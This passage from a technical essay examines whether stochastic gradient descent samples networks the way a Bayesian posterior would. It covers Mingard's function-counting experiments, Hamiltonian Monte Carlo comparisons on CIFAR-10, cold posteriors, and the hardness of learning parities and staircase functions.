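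To do this, they returned to the seven-input task with a different network, which had ten layers and used tanh, an S-shaped function, in its hidden units. In such networks, a larger spread of weights weakens the preference for simple functions. A spread of 1 gives a prior much like that of the usual networks, and a spread of 8 gives a less selective one.

A slightly weaker preference for simple functions can matter a great deal because there are so many complex ones. Roughly 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), these factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K) instead, the total at 100 bits is 256 times the total at 20 bits. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but the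 complex functions had more total probability because there were so many more of them.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues then predicted the complexity of the function that training would find:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the total prior probability of functions with complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and ε(K) is the error of the best functions at that complexity. The last factor is roughly the chance that such a function fits all the training examples. For example, a function wrong on 5% of inputs has about a 4% chance of fitting 64 random examples. They compared these predictions with a thousand training runs at each spread, using the variant of SGD that concentrates on recent mistakes. The predictions captured the main pattern for three target functions and several training set sizes. When the target was simple, the network with a spread of 8 usually found functions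 more complex than the target and generalised worse.

This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation with a fixed prior, but the comparison is coarse. Because it groups functions by complexity, it can't show whether SGD and the posterior favor different functions within a group. (On the same seven-input task, the researchers also found that SGD closely matched an exact Gaussian-process posterior for squared error.) The spread of weights is also a confounder, because it determines both the prior and the starting points of training. A run that starts from a complicated function may end at one simply because it doesn't move far. To separate the effect of the prior from that of the starting point, an experimenter could start the network with a spread of 1 and compare the results with the posterior for a spread of 8.

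On larger image tasks, they showed only that the error of trained networks rose with the spread of weights and the number of layers. These results are consistent with the Bayesian account but don't test it closely, because the networks were too big for them to calculate the posterior's predictions.

### Networks that learn features

The lead author of the 2021 experiments has since qualified their conclusion. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, asks again whether SGD is a Bayesian sampler and answers "Depends on the neural network". For small networks on simple tasks, he summarises the relation as

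log P_SGD(f | S) ≈ a log P_B(f | S) + constant

with a close to 1 and usually a little above it. If a is 1.2, two functions with posterior odds of 100 to 1 turn up in training at odds of about 250 to 1. Training then exaggerates the posterior's preferences but keeps their order.

Even this looser relation failed on CIFAR-10. Mingard trained a convolutional network many times and compared it with the matching Gaussian process. The two had similar overall accuracy but made mistakes on different images. The Gaussian process got two of the images wrong about 75% of the time, while the trained network got them wrong about 5% of the time. If mistakes on different images are roughly independent, no positive value of a can explain this, because raising probabilities to a positive power doesn't change which outcome is more likely.

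He attributes the difference to feature learning. The last layer of a network combines features that the earlier layers have computed from the input, such as the presence of a curve or an edge. In the wide networks of the 2021 experiments, the earlier layers stay close to their random starting weights, so training mainly changes how the last layer combines existing features. In most networks that developers use, training also changes the features. In one demonstration on handwritten digits, a network needed about 1,000 features to fit the training data when they were random and frozen, but only 20 when training could change them.

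The CIFAR-10 result is strong evidence that the Gaussian process approximates that network poorly, but weaker evidence that SGD departs from the network's own posterior. The infinite-width approximation leaves out feature learning, but a posterior over the weights of the actual, finite network could also favour useful features. Testing this would require sampling those weights directly with long chains of small random moves.

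A second experiment in the thesis found a different kind of departure, in which trained networks behaved like the Bayesian average rather than a single draw from the posterior. Mingard used Adam to train tanh networks with a large spread of weights on handwritten digits. With a spread of 5, the trained networks had an average error of 9.8%. Single samples from the Gaussian process had an average error of 41%, but averaging over the whole posterior reduced the error to about 10%.

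An average can do much better than its members. If each sample has a 60% chance of labeling a certain image correctly, a majority vote of thousands is almost always right. The training-level claim is about single draws, and it fails here even though the network's predictions are close to the best a Bayesian could make. A selection theorem about what most sampled networks have in common wouldn't automatically apply to a network whose predictions approximate their average.

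In the seven-input experiments, by contrast, a large spread of weights did lead training to complex functions, much as the posterior predicted. The experiments differed in task, network and optimiser, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. We also can't safely assume that the wide networks are typical of large modern systems. Mingard, Rees and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

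### Rare functions and hidden differences

Counting runs can only measure the probability of functions that come up repeatedly. To get repeats, Mingard and colleagues reduced each task to two classes, used at most 100 test examples, and removed the most common words from the film reviews. They estimate that doubling the test set would require roughly squaring the number of runs, for example from a million to a trillion. A language model outputs one of thousands of possible words at every step, so two runs would almost never produce the same function, even on a short test.

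If a function never appears in a million training runs, we can be fairly confident that SGD finds it less than three times in a million. But if its posterior probability is 10⁻²⁰, SGD could still find it a hundred trillion times as often as Bayesian sampling would, and the experiment wouldn't detect the difference. Close agreement on common kinds of networks is therefore not enough to dismiss concerns about a rare but dangerous kind.

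The digit experiment contains a hint that SGD finds rare functions more often than Bayesian sampling does. About 2.3% of the SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared among the million Bayesian samples, whereas only 0.04% of the Bayesian samples were functions that SGD never found. With equal numbers of runs and samples, identical distributions should have given about the same shares. Mingard also observes in his thesis that the less common functions all had a higher probability under SGD than under the posterior.

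Each common function also covers every network that gives the same 100 labels, even if those networks behave differently on other inputs. Suppose SGD and the posterior both give one such list of labels a probability of 50%. Within that group, 90% of the SGD runs but only 10% of the posterior samples might respond badly to blurred images, and the recorded frequencies would still match.

Differences in internal structure, such as the one between the pump inspector's two-state and three-state memories, are even harder to detect. Both designs count as the same function, so the totals could match even if SGD nearly always produced the three-state memory and sampling from the posterior nearly always produced the two-state one.

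A Gaussian process can't predict whether a trained network will have learned a compact memory or a world model, however many samples the experimenter draws. It gives probabilities for outputs and contains no weights to inspect, and the wide networks it describes keep essentially random features in their hidden layers. To test the training-level claim for internal structure, researchers would have to choose a task that more than one internal design can solve, sample finite networks from the posterior, train others with SGD, and compare their internal structure.

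## Does sampling a network's posterior give the same predictions as training it?

A Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, so it can't show whether SGD samples from the posterior of the finite network a developer trains. Testing that requires sampling the finite network's own weights. The closest practical approach is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which finds each new sample by simulating a ball rolling over the loss surface. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues used an enormous amount of computation to run HMC on modern networks.

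### Rolling a ball over the loss surface

Let U(θ) be the negative logarithm of the posterior, which is the total training loss plus a penalty that represents the prior. HMC treats U as a height, so probable weights lie in valleys. Each new sample takes four steps:

1. Push the ball in a random direction, by drawing a momentum r with variance 1 for every weight.
2. Let it roll without friction for a fixed time. The computer simulates this in many small steps, each using the slope of U on the whole training set.
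3. Compare the ball's total energy, H = U(θ) + |r|²/2, at the start and at the end.
4. Accept the new weights with probability exp(H_start − H_end), or with certainty if the energy fell. Otherwise, count the old weights again.

A real frictionless ball would keep its total energy constant, and HMC would accept every move, but simulating its motion in small steps introduces errors. Suppose U rises from 10 to 11.5 while the energy of motion falls from 3 to 1.7. The total rises from 13 to 13.2, so the chance of acceptance is exp(−0.2), or 82%. This rule corrects the errors exactly, so a long enough run, called a chain, visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability.

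Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics has no such correction and estimates slopes from batches, so it samples only approximately. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, call HMC the "gold standard" for this reason. But HMC also moves continuously through weight space, so high barriers can trap it, as they do Langevin dynamics.

### How the samples compare with trained networks

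The main network was a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers and about 270,000 weights, which classified the CIFAR-10 photographs. A second network classified film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues left out two common training techniques that don't fit a proper likelihood: data augmentation, which trains the network on flipped or shifted copies of each image, and batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch.

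For CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 small steps, and each step needed a pass through the whole training set. Three chains with hundreds of samples took tens of millions of passes on 512 of Google's TPU processors. Wenzel and colleagues trained a similar network with SGD in 200 passes.

The table compares the average prediction of the HMC samples with the predictions of methods that need less computation. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different starting points, and mean-field variational inference fits a separate Gaussian to each weight. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method predicts the same class as HMC. Distance measures how much a method's class probabilities differ from HMC's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

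| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.07 |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.19 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.12 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.11 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.14 |

The first row compares HMC chains with each other, so 94% is about the most agreement that another method could reach. Deep ensembles come within 2.5 points of that and are about as close to HMC as Langevin dynamics is, although they weren't designed to sample from a posterior. This is what we'd expect if SGD runs were roughly posterior draws. But the methods may also agree because most test images are easy.

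HMC also beat a single SGD network on the film reviews. But the photograph comparison put SGD at a disadvantage by leaving out data augmentation, which helps SGD a great deal. With augmentation, Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network reached 92.2% accuracy.

The training-level claim concerns single draws, and the evidence for it is less favourable. Izmailov and colleagues found that individual HMC samples were less accurate than individual SGD networks, so HMC's advantage comes from averaging. One reason is that posterior samples don't sit at the bottom of a valley. In a bowl-shaped valley, each direction adds ½ to a sample's total loss on average, whatever the curvature in that direction. If a network trained on 50,000 images has 10,000 such directions, the typical sample has an extra loss of 0.1 per image. An SGD run whose learning rate falls towards zero ends much closer to the bottom. SGD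 could therefore reach each valley with exactly the probability the posterior assigns to it and still return better networks than HMC. To separate the effect of which valley a network is in from the effect of its position there, an experimenter could run gradient descent from each HMC sample before comparing it with a trained network.

### Shifted data

The ranking changes on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur and other corruptions. HMC's accuracy fell to about 71%, compared with about 77% for deep ensembles. Izmailov and colleagues describe HMC as the worst method on this data, although a single SGD network also averaged about 71% in their results.

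Even an accurate sampler could have this weakness. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in every training image. The weights attached to it never affect the training loss, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sample gives them random values. If a corruption raises 100 such pixels to 1, and each weight has a prior variance of 0.2, the corruption adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 4.5 to a hidden unit's input. SGD with a penalty on large weights would have shrunk these weights towards zero, so the corruption would have little effect. Photographs rarely have pixels that are always black, but some combinations of pixels hardly vary in training, which causes the same problem. An abstract for a talk on *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* mentions an explanation for the poor results under shift, and remedies for them.

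For the training-level claim, the gap between 71% and 77% matters more than the tie with a single network. If SGD runs were draws from the posterior, the average prediction of many runs would approach that of many HMC samples on every input, corrupted or not. This gap is evidence that SGD runs are not draws from the ordinary posterior, provided that HMC sampled it properly.

### Did the chains cover the posterior?

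The usual check is R-hat, which divides the variance of all the chains' pooled samples by the average variance within each chain. If a weight averages 0 in one chain and 2 in another, with a variance of 1 in each, the pooled variance is 2 and R-hat is 2. If both chains cover the same range, R-hat is close to 1.

Izmailov and colleagues calculated R-hat for both predictions and weights. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. It was also small for most weights but very large for some, so they concluded that the chains were sampling from different distributions in weight space.

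Some of this mismatch is harmless. Suppose a network sums the outputs of two hidden units of the same kind, with outgoing weights near 1 and 3. A second chain may find the same network with the units swapped. If each weight has a variance of 0.01 within a chain, R-hat is 101 for both weights, although the two chains compute the same function. A layer of 16 units has about 20 trillion such orderings, and no chain needs to visit them all. But R-hat can also be large because the chains have settled in regions with different volumes or internal structures, and the statistic can't distinguish these cases.

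In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that the chains did not sample the true posterior. He points out that many weight settings can compute the same function, so good mixing among functions doesn't guarantee good mixing among weights. He suspects the chains jumped rapidly between basins and spent too much time in small basins, whose solutions generalise badly, and too little in the large basins of simple solutions.

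He was suspicious because, in his summary, the paper found that Bayesian ensembles generalise worse than networks trained with SGD, but it found the opposite on ordinary test data. His summary is accurate for single HMC samples and partly accurate for the corrupted images, where HMC did worse than deep ensembles and matched single networks. It fits Wenzel and colleagues' paper much better, since they found that the posterior's averaged predictions were worse than SGD's. Bushnaq expects exact Bayesian updating to do at least as well as SGD, so the results on ordinary data support his view of generalisation.

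His point about weight space still holds after this correction, but the mechanism he proposes seems unlikely. Frequent jumps don't favour small basins if the sampler follows HMC's acceptance rule. Suppose a large basin has 90% of the posterior probability and a small one has 10%. A sampler with a 10% chance of leaving the large basin on each move and a 90% chance of leaving the small one jumps often, but it still spends 90% of its time in the large basin. Izmailov and colleagues also call jumps between isolated modes "extremely unlikely".

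If so, the chains may jump too rarely. Each would then explore the region it first fell into, and the regions in the final sample would depend on where the chains started. If the large basin attracted only 10% of starting points, three chains would all miss it 73% of the time. HMC would then share SGD's bias towards accessible regions, and the two could agree with each other while both differed from the posterior. The paper's finding that one long chain represents the posterior about as well as several shorter ones is somewhat reassuring about predictions, but much less so about volumes, because three chains are far too few to estimate the relative probabilities of isolated regions.

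### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues used a Langevin method with batches to sample from the posteriors of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a network trained on film reviews. They compared the ordinary posterior, at temperature 1, with colder posteriors, which are sharper. At temperature 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. On CIFAR-10, they improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1 and were still better than SGD's at 0.0001. On film reviews, the best temperatures were about 0.01 to 0.2. The improvement at temperatures below 1 is called the cold posterior effect.

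Cooling multiplies the log-likelihood and the log-prior by the same factor, so it doesn't change which weights have the highest posterior density, but it does reduce the influence of volume. If SGD behaves like a cold posterior, volume determines which of two solutions is more likely only when their losses are very close.

Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether their sampler was at fault. They tested it on small networks with data generated from the network's own prior, for which temperature 1 must be best on average. Both their sampler and HMC did best at that temperature. Batch sizes from 32 to 256 made little difference to the main result, and a low temperature was always better. They also stopped sampling a trained network partway and switched back to SGD, and the network recovered its earlier accuracy. So the sampler hadn't destroyed whatever advantage SGD had gained from its starting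 point, perhaps because the sampler never moved far.

That left the likelihood and the prior. The likelihood could be wrong because of data augmentation, which Wenzel and colleagues had used on the photographs. If the altered copies of an image together carry as much information as five independent images, counting them as one example gives the data too little weight, and a temperature of about a fifth partly compensates. Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier experiments and found that the effect largely disappeared without augmentation. With HMC, they found that temperature 1 was close to the best. Wenzel and colleagues had reported that the effect remained in a modified ResNet with a proper likelihood, but they called that experiment slightly inconclusive, and Izmailov and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from its results. Augmentation can't explain the film-review result, because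 that network had a proper likelihood from the start.

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) proposes data curation as another cause of the cold posterior effect. The makers of a dataset may keep only images that several people label the same way. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for some image. The probability that three independent labellers all choose "cat" is 0.8³, or 51%, so the correct likelihood uses the cube of the network's probability. A standard likelihood uses the probability itself, which makes the log-likelihood a third of what it should be. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect.

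The prior is also a plausible cause. When Wenzel and colleagues drew untrained ResNets from their Gaussian prior, a typical network assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes, which is a poor initial belief about photographs. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect, and the effect was stronger in larger networks. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* adds that priors based on the data seem to weaken the effect in small models but strengthen it in large ones.

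These causes don't exclude one another. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) found that each could produce the effect by itself. The disagreement matters for the training-level claim because "the posterior" depends on a choice of likelihood, prior and temperature. If SGD differs from a posterior with a badly chosen likelihood, that is weak evidence that it also differs from one with a better likelihood.

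### What samplers can measure now

Most researchers don't have enough compute to run HMC, and for larger networks they use approximate samplers based on Langevin dynamics. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, argue that the known proofs that these samplers converge to the whole posterior probably don't apply to neural networks. Most of the proofs assume that the slope of the loss doesn't grow too quickly as the weights get larger, but it does in deep linear networks with two or more layers.

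With a loss of w⁴/4, whose slope is w³, and a step size of 0.1, a step without noise from w = 1 leads to 0.9. From w = 5, it overshoots to −7.5, and the next two steps lead to about 35 and −4,100. Random noise will eventually push any sampler with a fixed step size into the region where its steps diverge like this. HMC has an acceptance step that would reject such a jump, but the samplers that use less compute do not.

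Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested only whether a sampler can describe the region around one solution. They used deep linear networks, where the exact learning coefficient λ is known. They started five samplers at perfect solutions, in networks with up to about 100 million weights, and compared the samplers' estimates of λ with the true values. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. A version of Langevin dynamics that adapts its steps to each weight, as the optimiser RMSprop does, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked the solutions more reliably. Plain Langevin dynamics often broke down numerically at the step sizes where its average estimate was accurate.

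The errors also depended on the kind of solution. Plain Langevin dynamics underestimated λ at highly degenerate solutions but was accurate at ordinary ones, whereas the adaptive samplers overestimated it at ordinary ones. Someone comparing λ between a compact memory and a wasteful one could therefore mistake a sampler's bias for a real difference. On a small language model, the adaptive version gave consistent estimates, but there are no exact values to check them against.

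*Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that recent sampling methods have outperformed other approximations, and studies how they handle symmetries such as swapped units. But a good local sampler still can't supply the quantity that theorems about most optima need, because even a perfect estimate of λ at two solutions leaves out the constant c in the volume formula and the number of similar solutions elsewhere.

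### What would a match or a mismatch show?

If SGD and a posterior sampler both start from random weights and give the same predictions, they may have missed the same regions of weight space. Starting the sampler in several different ways would make the match more convincing, especially if chains that began far apart ended with the same proportions of each kind of network. Even then, matching predictions wouldn't show that the networks have the same internal structure, for the same reason that they don't in Mingard and colleagues' counts of functions.

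A mismatch may arise because the sampler hasn't converged, or because the experimenter chose a temperature or prior that doesn't match SGD. Repeating the comparison at a range of temperatures would help test whether temperature is the cause. If some colder posterior matched SGD on both ordinary and corrupted images, a theorist could use it in place of the usual one. If none did, the path of training would become the more likely explanation.

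A more direct test would start the sampler from networks that SGD has trained. Suppose SGD usually gives the pump inspector a three-state memory, and a sampler started from those networks soon moves to two-state memories and seldom returns. If the sampler is accurate, SGD must produce the wasteful three-state memory more often than sampling from the posterior would. If the sampler instead stays with three-state memories, either they are more probable under the posterior or the sampler is stuck there, and only chains started from two-state memories could help to tell which.

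## What can Bayesian learning find that gradient descent cannot?

For some tasks, we can work out what the posterior contains by counting, without a sampler. On a few of them, an exact Bayesian learner identifies the right function from a small number of examples, while SGD needs far more examples or doesn't find it in any feasible time.

### Three bits out of thirty

Suppose each example is a string of 30 random bits. The label is the parity of three particular bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows the form of the rule but not which three bits matter, so there are 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 candidate rules.

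Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example has a 50% chance of ruling out any given wrong candidate. After m examples, the expected number of wrong candidates that still fit is 4,059/2^m, which is about 1 after 12 examples and about 0.004 after 20. After 20 examples, a Bayesian learner that began with equal confidence in all 4,060 candidates has almost certainly found the answer.

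That learner's prior helps it a great deal because it covers only three-bit parities. A network's own prior covers vastly more functions. The network can represent the right one, since *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) constructs a parity of k bits with only k + 1 threshold units. For three bits, the first unit switches on when at least one bit is 1, the second when at least two are, and the third when all three are. The output adds the first, subtracts the second and adds the third, and the fourth unit only supplies a constant. But Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a randomly initialised network almost never has even a modest correlation with a parity of a few bits.

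Exact Bayesian updating over the weights would still not need an enormous dataset. Suppose networks that compute the right parity take up 2^(−1000) of weight space. Most other functions agree with the parity on about half of all inputs, so each example roughly halves their combined volume. After 1,010 examples, the posterior odds in favour of the parity are about 1,000 to 1. Functions that agree with the parity on more than half of inputs take longer to rule out, so the number of examples needed could be a few times larger. But that number grows only logarithmically as the parity's volume shrinks.

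### Why gradients carry so little signal

A learner that has guessed two of the three bits correctly does no better than chance, because a parity with one wrong bit is uncorrelated with the correct parity. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that it is close, and gradient descent relies on that kind of information.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves this formally. Let y be the label, either 1 or −1, let p be the network's output, and let g be the slope of that output with respect to one weight. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to that weight is E[(p − y)g], where E is the average over all inputs. Only the term −E[y g] depends on which parity is correct, and it measures the correlation between the label and g. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with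 g add up to at most the average of g².

If we scale g so that its average square is 1, the average squared correlation across the N candidates is therefore at most 1/N. For N = 4,060, a typical correlation is at most about 0.016. The noise in a slope averaged over b examples is about 1/√b, so it takes roughly 4,000 examples to reduce the noise to the size of the correlation. The theorem holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network has the same problem.

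The table shows how many examples a Bayesian learner needs for the expected number of remaining wrong candidates to fall below 0.01. It also shows the limit on a typical correlation.

| Relevant bits out of 30 | Candidates | Examples for the Bayesian | Limit on typical correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 435 | 16 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 19 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 22 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 24 | 0.0026 |
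| 10 | 30,045,015 | 32 | 0.00018 |

The number of examples a Bayesian learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, while the number needed for a clear gradient grows in proportion to the number of candidates, which is roughly n^k for k relevant bits out of n. If any subset of the 30 bits could be the relevant one, there are about a billion candidates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on random parities of this kind, using one hidden layer wide enough to represent every candidate. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

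### What SGD achieves on small parities

SGD can learn parities when only a few bits matter. Barak and colleagues tried parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with 15 network configurations and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, with a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. SGD can therefore solve the example of three bits out of thirty, although it uses many more examples than the Bayesian learner. With k relevant bits out of n, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, and the growth became steeper for larger n.

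SGD can find a signal in the average slope of the loss at the start of training. One example is a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, trained on a parity of 4 bits out of 31 with a loss that rewards agreement between output and label. The average slope at the start has a size of about 0.0025 for each relevant weight and 0.0003 for each irrelevant one, a large enough gap to identify the four bits. But the slope on a single example is 1, 0 or −1, so it takes about 80,000 examples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. A Bayesian learner choosing among the 31,465 possible sets of four bits would need about 22 examples.

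Barak and colleagues also ruled out that SGD finds the right bits by random search. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as some random searches would have by luck. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights. The weights on the relevant bits grew steadily while accuracy stayed near 50%, and then accuracy jumped.

SGD can also use more computation to learn from less data. When training reused the same examples many times and penalised large weights, networks sometimes learned a parity from far fewer than n^k examples, after memorising them. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) proves that a wider network can make up for a smaller dataset. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), networks trained with Langevin noise switched sharply from failure to success as the dataset grew, and moderate noise reduced the number of examples they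 needed.

These trade-offs have limits. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 75 million weights on 100,000 examples of the parity of 10 bits in a 100-bit string. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 10 bits, so a Bayesian learner would need about 51 examples. The transformer labelled every training example correctly but got only 50.7% of new ones right. Even with 20-bit strings, it got only 53.9% right.

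Singhal and colleagues then gave a language model 100 examples, asked it for up to five short programs that might explain them, and kept the program that did best on another 100. With the strongest models, this procedure recovered the rule exactly. The language model's biases play a similar part to a prior that favours short, recognisable programs, although the procedure isn't Bayesian updating. The result shows that 200 examples contained enough information to identify the rule, which SGD had failed to learn from 100,000.

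### How firm are the lower bounds?

Most proofs that parities are hard for gradient methods concern statistical-query learners. Such a learner queries averages over the data and receives answers with small errors, but has no access to single examples. Barak and colleagues note that it needs about n^k queries under constant noise. An SGD step resembles such a query because it uses a noisy average.

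Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal connection between SGD and statistical queries tenuous, because the proofs typically assume that an adversary chooses the errors or that the errors have a convenient structure, whereas SGD's errors come from the data. They therefore prove limits for ordinary SGD directly. They show that SGD cannot train a two-layer network on periodic functions, which extend parities to continuous inputs, in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs, d.

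In their argument, training is a kind of random walk. In a network with one hidden unit, each step adds some multiple of the current input to the unit's weights. If the slope carries almost no signal, these additions point in all directions, and the weights' alignment with the relevant direction stays at around 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates in each input. For d = 10,000, that is 0.01, so the slope remains as uninformative as before.

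On easier tasks, the gap can be modest. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies functions that depend on a few directions in the input. In one experiment, a single-neuron network needed about 12 times as much data as the theoretical threshold for the best algorithm. An estimate based on Bayesian learning would be somewhat too optimistic there.

### Pseudorandom functions

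Parities are hard for SGD, but not for every efficient method. If the labels contain no noise, each example gives an equation in the unknown bits, and a computer can solve the system by elimination. Cryptographers want functions that no efficient method can learn, such as pseudorandom functions. Anyone with a pseudorandom function's secret key can calculate its outputs quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length) can distinguish the outputs from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage.

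The function is quick to calculate, so a network of moderate size can compute it with the key stored in its weights. Suppose the key has 128 bits and each example reveals one output bit. After 148 examples, the expected number of wrong keys that still fit is 2^128/2^148, or about one in a million, so a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over keys has almost certainly found the right one. A learner with a prior over weights might instead need one example for each bit of the weights that must be correct, perhaps 10,000 in total, which is still a tiny fraction of the number of possible inputs.

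SGD can't do this if it trains for only polynomial time. Suppose it could learn to predict 60% of new outputs. Then anyone could test an unknown source by training a network on some of its outputs and checking the network's predictions of others. The network would get about 50% right for coin flips and 60% for the pseudorandom function, so the test would distinguish the two, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out. The argument assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It doesn't depend on the architecture, the starting weights or the learning rate.

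The same argument rules out every other efficient learner, including an HMC chain of feasible length, so it shows how much computation exact Bayesian updating can require rather than a particular weakness of SGD. Singhal and colleagues tested a related task, with labels derived from SHA-256, a standard cryptographic scrambling function. Every method scored between 44% and 54%, including the language-model search that had solved the parities. SHA-256 has no secret key and a short program computes it, so an exact Bayesian with a prior over short programs would have found the rule.

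### What SGD learns first

Parities are so hard because SGD has to find all the relevant bits at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four unknown bits out of d, where each bit z is 1 or −1:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄

The second function is a parity. The first, called a staircase, contains the same parity along with three simpler terms. SGD can find z₁ from the term that contains only z₁. Once the network responds to z₁, SGD again has to search for only one bit to find z₂ from the term z₁z₂. It can then find z₃ and z₄ in the same way.

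Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with the leap. When a function's terms are put in order, each term adds some number of new bits to those already used. The leap is the largest number added by any term, in the order that keeps this maximum smallest. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the best order adds one bit, then two, then four, so the leap is 4. They conjecture that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, a standard network needs d^(L−1) steps to learn a function whose leap L is at least 2, and d steps if the leap is 1.

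| Function of bits out of 100 | Leap | Approximate steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The parity and the staircase would be about equally easy for a Bayesian learner, and a few dozen examples would be enough for either. There are more possible staircases (94 million) than parities (3.9 million) because the order of the bits matters in a staircase.

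Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, learned by two-layer networks with a modified SGD that trains the layers separately. In their experiments with ordinary SGD, the loss plateaus before each leap, which fits the wider conjecture. Barzilai and Shamir prove a lower bound of the same form for ordinary SGD on a broad set of networks, using a closely related measure of difficulty.

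What SGD has already learned therefore affects what it can learn next. The exact posterior on a fixed dataset doesn't depend on the order of the examples, because it multiplies all their likelihoods together. With SGD, the order can change the result. For example, the single weight in the earlier network starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.05. Training on input 2 with answer 6, and then on input 1 with answer 1, gives a weight of 1.72. In the reverse order, the weight ends at 1.8.

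In a network this simple, the difference would fade with further training. In a large network, the order can influence which solution training reaches. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) discusses a result that SGD on shuffled data acts as if the loss had an extra penalty, whose form depends on the particular shuffle. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews experiments on curriculum learning, where researchers control the order of the training examples, and describes effects on generalisation and the course of training. A comparison with Bayes is fair only once both learners have seen the same data, because a Bayesian who has seen only the easy examples will also have different beliefs.

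### Does natural data contain the steps?

Defenders of the Bayesian picture can reply that parities of uniformly random bits are an unusually hard test for SGD, and that even a small departure from uniform randomness can help it. When the bits are uniformly random, the label of a three-bit parity has zero covariance with every individual bit. If each bit is instead 1 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, independently of the rest, the label has a covariance of about 0.19 with each relevant bit and 0 with every other bit, so a learner can find the relevant bits one at a time.

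Real tasks may also supply intermediate steps, as a staircase does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on inputs made of several images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, with the parity of the directions as the label. With enough images per input, a network trained on this label alone made no progress, even after 20,000 steps. When they also trained part of the network to recognise each line's direction, 2,500 steps were enough. Human-written text may contain many such intermediate labels, because writers explain simple ideas as well as the complicated ones that depend on them.

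This reply is plausible, but it has to hold for the particular structure the theorist cares about. A dataset can contain good intermediate steps towards learning grammar but none towards learning a compact way to track hidden causes. Barak and colleagues list as an open question how far real problems, such as language processing, involve parity-like searches.

### Networks built to imitate other learners

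A second reply is that SGD as such doesn't have these limits. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that SGD can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, if a designer chooses the right network and starting weights. The starting weights aren't random, but they don't depend on the function to be learned. They set up the network so that each SGD step carries out part of the efficient algorithm. With such a network, SGD learns parities in polynomial time.

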